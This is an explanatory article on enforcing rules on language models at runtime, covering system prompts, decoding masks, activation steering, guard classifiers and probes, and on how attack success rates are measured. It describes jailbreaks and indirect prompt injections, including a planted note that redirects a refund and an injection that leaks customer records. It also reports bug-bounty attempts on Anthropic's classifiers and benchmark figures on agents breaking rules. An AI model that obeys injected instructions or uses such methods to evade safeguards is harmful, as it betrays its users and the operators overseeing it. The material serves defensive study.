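# Runtime enforcement of behavioural constraints on language models, and how attack success rates are measured against them

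## What runtime enforcement is and what an attack success rate counts

Runtime enforcement means applying rules to a language model while it handles requests, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Training can also make a model follow rules, but it does so by adjusting those weights. At runtime, a developer can apply a rule through the text the model receives, the software that picks its words, programs that screen its inputs and outputs, or a check on the actions it proposes. Researchers and developers usually report how well such a rule holds as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden goals that attackers manage to reach.

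An online shop might have an assistant that answers customers and can issue refunds, but only after checking who the customer is. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, has a similar rule in its retail policy. The agent must establish the customer's identity at the start of the conversation, through an email address or a name and postcode, even if the customer has already supplied a user id. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints a nearly identical policy from an earlier version of the benchmark. In the shop example, the assistant is allowed to both check identity and issue refunds, but it breaks the rule if it issues the refund first.

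### The path of a request

The shop first writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before the customer's message and everything else the model receives. The model uses the combined text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The decoding software picks a token and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete. The output may be a reply or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function, such as "look up order" or "issue refund", and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes this as a loop that runs until an exit condition is met, such as a reply with no tool call. A system that runs such a loop is an agent.

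The shop can enforce its refund rule at several points along this path, and what enforcement can achieve depends a good deal on the point chosen.

The easiest way to impose a constraint is to write it in the system prompt. The shop adds a sentence forbidding refunds before an identity check, and a well-trained model will mostly comply. But the model receives that sentence in the same stream of text as the customer's message, and nothing in the software forces it to rank one above the other. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

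The next place to check is the input. A guard classifier, which scores a text and triggers a block if the score is above a threshold, can screen the customer's message before the model processes it. In a refund example from OpenAI's guide, a message demanding $1,000 passes through two model-based classifiers, a moderation service and simple rules such as length limits and word lists, and only a message that clears these checks can lead to the refund function. Such screening will stop crude attempts, but it cannot establish identity, because "I'd like my money back for order 4417" reads the same whether or not the sender bought anything. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also counts retrieved tool results and stored memory among the inputs a guardrail has to validate.

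Enforcement can also happen during generation. The decoding software could block the tokens that name the refund function until the identity lookup has succeeded, or a program could score the partial text or the model's internal activations while the model is generating. *Trust The Typical* (2026) adds a text-scoring check to vLLM, a program for serving models. It reports negligible added running time even with frequent checks, though the developers measured this themselves and on only one type of processor, the NVIDIA H200.

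An output check examines the finished reply before it reaches the customer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) treats this as the final enforcement point, which can block a bad reply even after an attack has influenced the agent. The survey notes that output checks take more time and computation than input checks, because they must wait for the model and then process more text. For the shop, an output check could catch a reply that discloses somebody else's address. A check that covers only replies does little about refunds, because the agent may already have called the refund function. Blocking the reply would then keep the customer from being told about the refund but wouldn't reverse it.

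That leaves the tool call, where a policy monitor can compare each proposed action with written rules before the action runs. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for such rules, in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and an intervention. In its motivating example, an agent is about to transfer money, and if the recipient is not a verified family member, the program pauses and asks the user to confirm. The refund rule can be written the same way. The trigger is a call to the refund function, the condition is that the log shows no successful identity lookup, and the intervention is to stop. Asking the user to confirm would be useless here, since the user's identity is in doubt. The check does not depend on how persuasive the customer's message was, so it suits the refund rule better than any of the text screens.

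Even so, a monitor can check only the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. They derive that five of these paths escape every type of control they consider except one in the operating system's kernel. Their standard test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths, so much of that result rests on analysis of the designs. For example, if the shop's assistant can also run code that contacts the payment service directly, a check on the refund function will miss those requests.

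The shop could also build the payment system to reject any refund that lacks a verified customer session. This is ordinary access control, which OpenAI's guide recommends combining with guardrails. The payment system is probably the best place to enforce a rule this precise. But many rules, such as "do not give dangerous medical advice", are too imprecise to enforce by checking a database field.

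### Runtime rules and trained rules

A developer trains rules into a model by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning from people's ratings. These rules need no extra program and stay in the model wherever it runs. But changing them takes more training, every customer gets the same version, and nobody can read them in the weights.

The shop can hardly use this option. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who queries it, and the shop is a deployer. The developer has no reason to teach one shop's refund procedure to a model that other businesses also use, some of which may be happy to refund small sums without a check. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a higher-stakes example, in which a hospital may forbid an agent to adjust medication doses automatically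 while a research lab may allow it.

A runtime rule suits this situation because the shop can change it in an afternoon, set it differently for business customers, and show it to an auditor. An auditor can read a written rule or a prompt, but a guard classifier is harder to inspect because its effective rule is in its trained weights. Runtime and trained rules also work together. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents its external verifier for agents' tool calls as a way to catch mistakes that a model still makes after safety training.

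Each check adds computation. Wang and colleagues report overheads of milliseconds for their rules, but *Persona Guardrail* runs a language model with 30 billion parameters on both inputs and outputs. Checks also produce false refusals, where the system blocks a customer's legitimate request.

A check can fail independently of the model, so a sound classifier can catch the model's failures, but a faulty one can lock out honest customers even when the model works perfectly. Suppose the model gives in to 10% of attacks and the check misses 10% of them. If the two failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the same attacks defeat both, 10% get through, as many as without the check. NIST warns that detection systems are open to attack themselves and may have correlated failures with the models they monitor, so multiplying the two percentages can understate the attack success rate.

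Runtime rules also constrain users far better than they constrain operators, because whoever runs the model can switch the checks off. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on models in use, and finds that fifteen are based on commercial technology already in production. But they are ready only for cases where the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

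### Who attacks whom

The attacks on these rules fall into two families, and NIST separates them by the identity of the attacker.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For example, someone chatting with the shop's assistant gets it to issue a refund without the identity check, and the shop bears the loss. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never talks to the assistant but plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a product review or a note attached to a parcel. These instructions make the model act against the user's intent. The victim is often the user. For example, an honest customer asks about a delivery, and the agent sends the refund for that customer's order to a stranger. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes a similar case in which an injected prompt leads a data-lookup agent to send out raw customer records instead of a summary.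 NIST calls this kind of attack *indirect* prompt injection, because it also uses the term direct prompt injection for cases where the user types the overriding instructions.

The difference affects where a defence has to sit. A classifier on the customer's message can catch a jailbreak but not the planted note, which arrives later in a tool result. A monitor on the refund function can check the refund call in both attacks, but if it checks only identity, it will approve the stolen refund when the honest customer has already completed that check. The monitor would also need a rule about where the money goes.

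### What the rate counts

To measure how well the refund rule holds, a tester first writes down the forbidden goals in plain words, for example "refund order 4417 without checking who I am". These are the base requests. The tester then applies attacks to them and counts:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{base requests for which an attack succeeded}}{\text{all base requests}}$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is a little misleading, because the rate is a share of base requests, not of attacks. Suppose a tester has 200 base requests and tries ten attacks on each. If 30 of the 2,000 attacks succeed, and they fall on 24 different requests, the ASR is 24 out of 200, or 12%, although only 1.5% of the attacks worked.

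The shop can learn very little from the 12% alone. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is only defined once the tester has fixed what counts as success, which goals are in scope, what the attacker may do and how many tries add up to one result. They draw an analogy with clinical trials, where nobody would call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. They argue that published comparisons of ASRs often have this form.

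Every attack success rate depends on four choices, one of which is the baseline it is compared with. A rate of 12% with the defence in place is a large improvement if the assistant gave in on 60% of the base requests without it, but almost no improvement if it gave in on 13%. The tester could also send the base requests with no attack. If the assistant grants 11% of those, the problem lies mostly with the assistant, not the attacks.

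The 200 base requests have to be real violations. If the shop's policy waives the identity check for parcels lost in the post, and half of the requests concern lost parcels, the attacks that succeed on that half don't break the rule.

An attack success rate depends on the number of attempts per request. A one-shot rate uses one attack and one response for each base request. A best-of-K rate counts the attack on a request as successful if any of K attempts succeeds, so on the same attempts it is never lower than the one-shot rate. The 12% above is a best-of-10 rate.

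A judge then decides whether each attempt worked. The judge can be a person, a word list, a classifier or another language model. A word list that searches replies for "your refund is on its way" would count as successes cases in which the assistant announced a refund but never called the function. The shop can check its payment log to see whether a refund was made. When the forbidden output is text, such as dangerous instructions, there is no such log, so the ASR depends on how the judge classifies the text.

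### True and false positives

An assistant that refuses every refund has an ASR of zero and is worthless to the shop, so the ASR needs a companion figure for the harm done to honest customers. For a detector such as a guard classifier, the usual pair is the true positive rate, the share of real cases that it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. With invented counts for 1,000 messages to the shop:

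| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary messages | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The true positive rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is 18 out of 900, or 2%. If every flag triggers a block, those 18 messages are false refusals.

How much it matters that the classifier flags 2% of ordinary messages depends on how rare attacks are. In the table, one message in ten is an attack. If only one in a thousand were, then out of a million messages the same classifier would flag 900 attacks and 19,980 ordinary messages, so about 96% of the messages it blocked would come from honest customers.

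The ten missed attacks don't translate directly into an ASR either, because the model may still refuse some of them and the monitor on the refund function may stop others. However, a persistent attacker may need only one of the ten. Judges also have true and false positive rates, and their mistakes directly affect the ASR.

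## Rules applied through prompts, decoding and internal activations

A deployer can influence generation itself by adding instructions to the text the model receives, changing how the decoding software picks tokens, or altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Adding instructions only requires editing text, while altering activations requires a copy of the model's weights.

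### Rules in the system prompt

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that developers train models to prioritise the system prompt rather than programming that priority directly, although people often compare it to privilege in computing. The model therefore has only a learned tendency to follow the shop's refund rule.

*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models obey rules given in a prompt. It used 14 short scenarios modelled on computer security and children's games. Nine of the 19 rules forbade something, such as revealing a secret key, and ten required something, such as a set reply. A few lines of code checked each reply against the rule, so no human or model had to judge the results. Some test messages had nothing to do with the rule, some asked the model outright to break it, and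 some used simple tricks. Almost all the models failed a significant share of the cases, though GPT-4 was nearly perfect. Moving the rules from the user's message to the system message had little effect. On a ten-point scale, GPT models gained up to 0.5 points, while Claude and Llama-2 models lost up to 0.3.

Models have improved considerably since then, but unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security vendor HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which two instructions conflict. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases when a user contradicted it, and followed the user's instructions in 69.6% of cases when text returned by a tool contradicted them. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Averages were above 96% when there was no conflict, so most of the failures come from the conflict rather than a general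 inability to do the task.

Compliance also depended on the type of rule. Models followed a ban on one named tool in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. The ban on one named tool is the closest match to the shop's refund rule, and even 89.5% compliance would be poor protection for a function that pays out money.

Stricter wording can improve compliance. On 99 shared scenarios, McCauley and colleagues raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% by adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The average fell to 85.0% with a third version that also prescribed the exact refusal to give. To pass with that version, a model had to follow the original rule and give the prescribed refusal, so the fall doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

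The newest models still break rules when they work as agents. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the best-scoring models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, committed violations in 22 to 24% of their runs. Both models came out after *IH-Benchmark*, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, so these figures don't show whether rule-following has improved since then.

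A firmer prompt could raise compliance simply by making the model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects by treating a model's refusals as a detector's flags. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and *F* the share of safe ones, they compute

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

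where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means that the refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

Across 13 models, *c* fell from 0.506 under vaguely worded prompts to 0.363 under the strictest prompts, which gave explicit conditions and a default for doubtful cases. The change in *d′*, from 2.36 to 2.41, was not statistically significant. The formulas imply that a model with these average values would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones under the vague wording, and about 80% and 5.8% under the strictest.

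The evidence for that result is stronger for the ten open-weight models, which answered 850 requests under each prompt, than for the three proprietary ones, which answered at most 30. The automated labels are also noisy, as a human rater agreed with them on only 72 of 105 responses.

Models also fail more often as the number of rules grows. In the 2025 study, Mu and colleagues added between one and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a text-adventure game. The pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules increased, even though nobody tried to make the models break them. The real system prompts they collected had 5.1 rules on average. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested up to 160 rules for a short essay and found that, from 80 rules on, none of its five models produced a response that satisfied them all. This standard is severe, since a model that followed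 each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all of them in only 1.7% of responses.

Models also follow some rules less reliably than others. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a conversational agent in a randomised trial and found that rules about countable things, such as a length limit, changed its behaviour in the intended direction, while rules about its manner had much less effect. For example, the agent's prompt included an instruction to ask gently challenging questions, but it did so in only 1.2% of its turns.

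### Reminders and marked text

One remedy is to repeat the instruction. *PrimeGuard* (2024) describes an early version by Xie and colleagues, who reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by wrapping each user's query in a system prompt that stressed ethical behaviour. For agents, *RAISED* (2026) describes prompt sandwiching, in which the software restates the user's task after every tool result. This needs no training or second model, but it lengthens the context with every call.

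Repeating a rule helps only if the model has lost track of it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) measures the opposite case, in which a model restates its constraints with at least 80% accuracy but still delivers a proposal that stretches or breaks one.

Another remedy, aimed at prompt injection, is to mark the text that the model should not take instructions from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two versions. The software can put special markers before and after a retrieved document, or replace every space in the document with a marker so that the marking runs throughout. In both cases the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.

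For its Gemini models, Google's team tried a variant that inserts a control token into retrieved emails at fixed intervals. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted parts of a prompt, which are usually a small portion of it. The team's experiments suggested that the method works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction. If so, its success is weak evidence that the model has learned to tell trusted sources from untrusted ones.

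*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally states a basic limit of marking. If the marking never turns two different texts into the same marked text, it is reversible. Then, for any model that reacts to the raw text in a certain way, there is a possible model that reacts to the marked text in the same way. Whether the marking protects anyone therefore depends on the model, and the marking software can't check that.

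McCauley and colleagues found this dependence when they added warnings about tool results to the system prompt. A detailed warning raised compliance from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20 but only from 5.4% to 5.5% for Qwen 3 235B. According to *PARSE* (2026), marking gives the model no useful signal when the injected text reads like the document around it. A planted note in the shop's ordinary business language would be an example.

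All these methods work with any model the shop can send text to, including one rented from a provider, and their main overhead is the extra tokens on each request. They are all vulnerable because an attacker can also write text. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), for instance, a system prompt that banned a single word resisted old attacks on one model but failed almost completely once the testers adapted their attacks to it.

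### Constrained decoding

The decoding software can turn some rules from requests into hard limits. At each step a program works out the set *A* of tokens that the rule allows next. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. If *p(v)* is the model's probability for token *v*, the software samples from

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/Z & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\text{with}\qquad Z = \sum_{w \in A} p(w)$$

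Suppose that the shop's assistant has to pick its next action, that each action is a single token, and that the customer has not yet passed the identity check. The rule then bans the refund token, which leaves *Z* = 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| issue_refund | 0.60 | 0 |
| look_up_customer | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| reply | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The model still scores the refund highest, but the software can't select it. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) draws the same contrast with prompting and fine-tuning, which only make a token more or less likely. In practice the rule is usually a grammar, a formal description of all permitted outputs, and a parser tracks what may come next. If the parser is exact, every finished output fits the grammar.

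The guarantee doesn't cover what the output means or whether the model finishes it. A grammar can require that a refund call contain a four-digit order number and an amount below $50, but the model can still enter another customer's order number, which also satisfies the grammar. The gap is wider in free text, where an assistant barred from using the word "refund" can still promise that the money is on its way back.

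Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the outputs it permits. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits and a grammar under which a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. The grammar permits 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model assigns all five-digit strings the same probability, each permitted string should have a probability of 1/17. But masking works one token at a time. The first digit is 0 half of the time, and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0, so 00000 makes up half of all outputs and each of the other permitted strings makes up 1/32.

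*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion grows when the permitted tokens had little probability before masking. If the model had put 99% on the refund token, the mask would scale up the remaining 1% a hundredfold, and the assistant's next action would come from options that the model had rated as very unlikely. The mask would block that refund, but the shop might get a strange reply.

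To use the method, a deployer has to control the decoding software or use a provider that offers constrained output. The parser adds some computation at every token. Whoever sets the constraint also gains control over the model's output. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) notes that constraints can steer a model towards unsafe content as well as away from it.

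### Shifting probabilities instead of forbidding tokens

A grammar cannot express a rule such as "no dangerous medical advice". Safety-aware decoding tries to enforce such rules by making safe continuations more likely, without ruling any continuation out. *SafeDecoding* (2024) relies on the model still giving some probability to the opening words of a refusal, even when a jailbreak succeeds. It raises the probability of those sequences and lowers that of sequences that serve the attacker. If the probability of "Sorry" as the first word rises from 20% to 70%, for example, the model will usually refuse, but not always.

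Enforcing a rule during decoding requires a way to tell which continuations are safe. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) observes that most methods of this kind need fine-tuning and at least one run of the large model for every output token. They therefore lose some of the convenience of a runtime rule, and they are hard to combine with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by accepting several tokens in a single step.

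Speculative decoding can weaken a model's defences. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that looser standards for accepting tokens barely reduce performance on ordinary benchmarks but raise attack success rates disproportionately. A deployer who tunes only for speed and usefulness could easily miss this. To combine speed with safety, *SafeSpec* (2026) adds a small risk detector to the large model and rolls back output that it flags. It reports a 15% reduction in attack success on Qwen3-32B, with generation still about twice as fast as normal on harmless tasks.

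### Steering activations

While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes it to the next layer. Activation steering changes that list on the way:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, *v* is a fixed vector and *α* sets the strength. To find a vector for refusal, researchers record the activations at the last token of prompts that the model refuses and of prompts that it answers (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaSteer*). They then subtract the average for the answered prompts from the average for the refused ones. Adding the difference during generation pushes the model towards refusing.

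Altering a model's internal activations to restore refusal tends to push it towards refusing everything. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports tests at different layers and strengths on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, under a jailbreak. The best settings restored refusal of 71–83% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40–50% of harmless ones. At higher strengths, it stopped producing usable text. A monitor that read the same internal signal without altering it caught every harmful prompt in that test and flagged no harmless ones.

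Conditional steering tries to keep the benefit by adding the vector only when a detector fires:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \operatorname{sim}(h, u) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The vector *u* represents the kind of request to be caught, *sim* measures how closely the activation points in the same direction, and *θ* is a threshold. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), known as CAST, the software checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, the software adds the refusal vector for every token of the reply. The check takes little compute, but it can't respond to a reply that turns harmful halfway through. The results also depend heavily on the layer, strength and threshold. *AlphaSteer* replaces the threshold with a matrix fitted to yield almost nothing for harmless prompts and the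 refusal vector for malicious ones.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested both of these methods and two others on failures that each model had produced. For each harmful prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or its alarming words. Steering could strongly suppress harmful responses to the variants but severely degrade responses to the harmless prompts, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. The harmless prompts were chosen to resemble forbidden requests, so the losses would be smaller in ordinary traffic, although a pharmacy's customers often ask questions of this kind.

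Steering can also change behaviours other than the intended one. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found widespread side effects. The similarity between two steering vectors predicted these effects poorly. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), a vector intended to make Llama-3-8B more compliant on ordinary tasks cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 86% to 30%.

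There is some evidence that steering can help enforce written rules as well as general refusal. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used it to raise Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% when the user's request conflicted with it. This result comes from one model and four conflicts over matters such as formatting.

The addition takes almost no compute. Most of the work is in collecting the prompts, searching for settings and testing for side effects, and a deployer may have to repeat all of it for each new model. The deployer also needs access to the activations, which most companies that rent a model through an API don't have. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that access, including people who want it to violate its constraints, and *Genesis Steering* (2026) found that the same vectors that make a model refuse harmless requests can also make it comply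 with harmful ones.

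## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Guard classifiers can enforce rules that are too vague to express as a formal grammar, such as a ban on help with chemical weapons. Most need access only to the text, so they work with any model. The main difficulty is training them to distinguish forbidden text from similar harmless text.

### From a written policy to a block

Every guard classifier starts from a policy that lists what to block. In the simplest kind, the list is built in. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a language model fine-tuned on a fixed set of hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. It labels a user's message or a model's reply "safe" or "unsafe", and gives the category if it is unsafe. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, handles images as well as text. The shop could install it without training anything, but would have to accept Meta's interpretation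 of each category, and no category covers refunds without an identity check. Researchers also use Llama Guard to judge whether an attack succeeded.

A developer who wants a different policy can train a new classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic does this. Their policy, which they call a constitution, lists restricted and permitted categories in plain language. In their chemistry example, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. They found the permitted list essential for limiting false refusals.

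Anthropic generates most of the training examples. A helpful-only model, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests, writes queries for every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and applying known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Finally, the developers add a large pool of harmless text from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

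The developers fine-tune a language model on these labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text is harmful. When the policy changes, they can edit the constitution and repeat the process. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, classifiers generally caught more attacks at the same false positive rate when they were larger, trained on more data, or trained on more kinds of altered text.

The developer still has to choose a threshold for the score. A low threshold catches more attacks but blocks more honest users. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. A threshold chosen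 this way suits the traffic used to set it, so a chemistry publisher using the same classifier could see many more false refusals.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The system uses one classifier to score the prompt before the model answers. A second classifier estimates, after each token the model generates, the probability that the complete output will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the software stops the reply. Users can therefore read the reply as it is generated instead of waiting for a check on the finished text, but they may see the beginning of a harmful answer.

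To train the output classifier, the developers have to predict a label for the whole output from only part of it. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,\,p_t)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the complete output of *T* tokens is harmful and 0 if not, and *p_t* is the classifier's estimate of *y* after *t* tokens. The first term, with weight *λ*, is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model. The second term penalises estimates that are far from *y*.

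At first, each estimate depends only on the score at its own token. During training the developers gradually replace it with the highest estimate so far:

$$p_t = \max_{s \le t}\,\sigma(z_s)$$

where *z_s* is the raw score at token *s* and *σ* converts it into a probability. The maximum matches the way the classifier works in use, because once the software has stopped a reply, later harmless tokens can't restart it. Training on the maximum from the beginning can be unstable, since only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights.

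Sharma and colleagues tested the system on a static set of jailbreak attempts built around ten requests about chemical weapons. They held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with only its own safety training, complied with 86% of the held-out attempts. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a figure of 4.4% when the model is protected by both classifiers.

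The 86% is high partly because the developers removed every prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, leaving only attacks that work on a model without safeguards. Both percentages are shares of attempts, not of the ten base requests. At 4.4%, roughly 250 attempts still succeeded, so an ASR that counted a request as reached after any success could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Sharma and colleagues report only that no single technique worked on all ten requests.

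On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The rise was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The system that people spent thousands of hours attacking was an earlier prototype, not the one these figures describe. Its constitution was wider, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too high a rate for a commercial assistant. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the research, distinguishes the two systems and claims only that the updated one was similarly robust on synthetic evaluations.

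For the prototype test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for an attack that answered all ten target questions. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), according to Sharma and colleagues. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give. Nine answered more than six to that standard. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers.

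One report did seem to answer everything, but this was because an error in the surrounding software sometimes let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different versions of the system. The success rate was about 16% for the helpful-only model, 14% for the model with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. These rates differ greatly from the 86% and 4.4%, although they concern the same kind of defence. The testers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, and the changed questions got fewer harmful details even from an unguarded model.

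The first generation did not hold completely. Anthropic later reported that people found one universal jailbreak against it in a bug bounty programme.

### Scoring a reply together with its prompt

When the input and output classifiers are separate, the output classifier scores the reply without the prompt. Further testing showed that the system missed some exchanges whose harm was apparent only in context. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then scores each new batch of output tokens together with everything before it.

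The change needed no new training method because the developers found that their ordinary input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. But a classifier the size of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, now had to process every output, where an even smaller model had done so before. As a result, the safeguard used about 50% more compute than the older system.

Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, under two of the attacks they had found. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. They did not find this reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

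### Cascades

Most traffic is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of it is wasteful. In a cascade, a cheap classifier scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decides whether to block. If the first stage costs *c₁* per exchange, the second costs *c₂*, and the first escalates a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

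In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of exchanges to it. On average, the cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second-stage classifier on every exchange, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that compute. After newer models and more efficient software were added, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

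Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because the system refuses an honest user only if both stages flag the exchange. But if the first stage misses an attack, the second never receives it. The developers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

### Activation probes

In the formula, the first stage accounts for three quarters of the cost, so a nearly free first stage would save most of the money. An activation probe is close to free because it is a small classifier that scores activations the guarded model has already computed. Unlike steering, it does not alter them.

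Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which is about as simple as a classifier can be:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

The vector *ψ_t* holds the activations at token *t* from all the model's layers, joined into one list. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in *W*, adds up the results and the constant *b*, and converts the sum *z_t* into a probability. Training sets *W* and *b*. According to the paper's calculations, such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

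A score at each token is noisy, and one false spike would stop a harmless reply. During training the developers therefore average the raw scores over the last *M* = 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The token scoring 8 would alone give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is (15 × −4 + 8)/16 = −3.25, which gives about 4%. In use, the software keeps a running average that gives older tokens less weight, since this requires storing only one number.

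The other change concerns the beginnings of harmful exchanges, which are often innocent. A polite opening about laboratory safety can lead to a harmful answer or a harmless one. If training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to give such openings a middling score. Instead, the developers weight each token's penalty in proportion to

$$w_t \propto e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$$

with *τ* set to 1. Tokens that the probe considers harmless have low scores and hardly count, even in an exchange that ends badly. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange has a high weight and a heavy penalty. Both changes reduced the share of attacks that the probe missed, and using them together worked best.

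On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the low-compute classifier from the first cascade and slightly more than the high-compute one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging its score with the high-compute classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging the two classifiers' scores. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the high-compute classifier's than the low-compute classifier's were, so the probe and the high-compute classifier more often missed different attacks. Pairing them reduces correlated failures but doesn't eliminate them.

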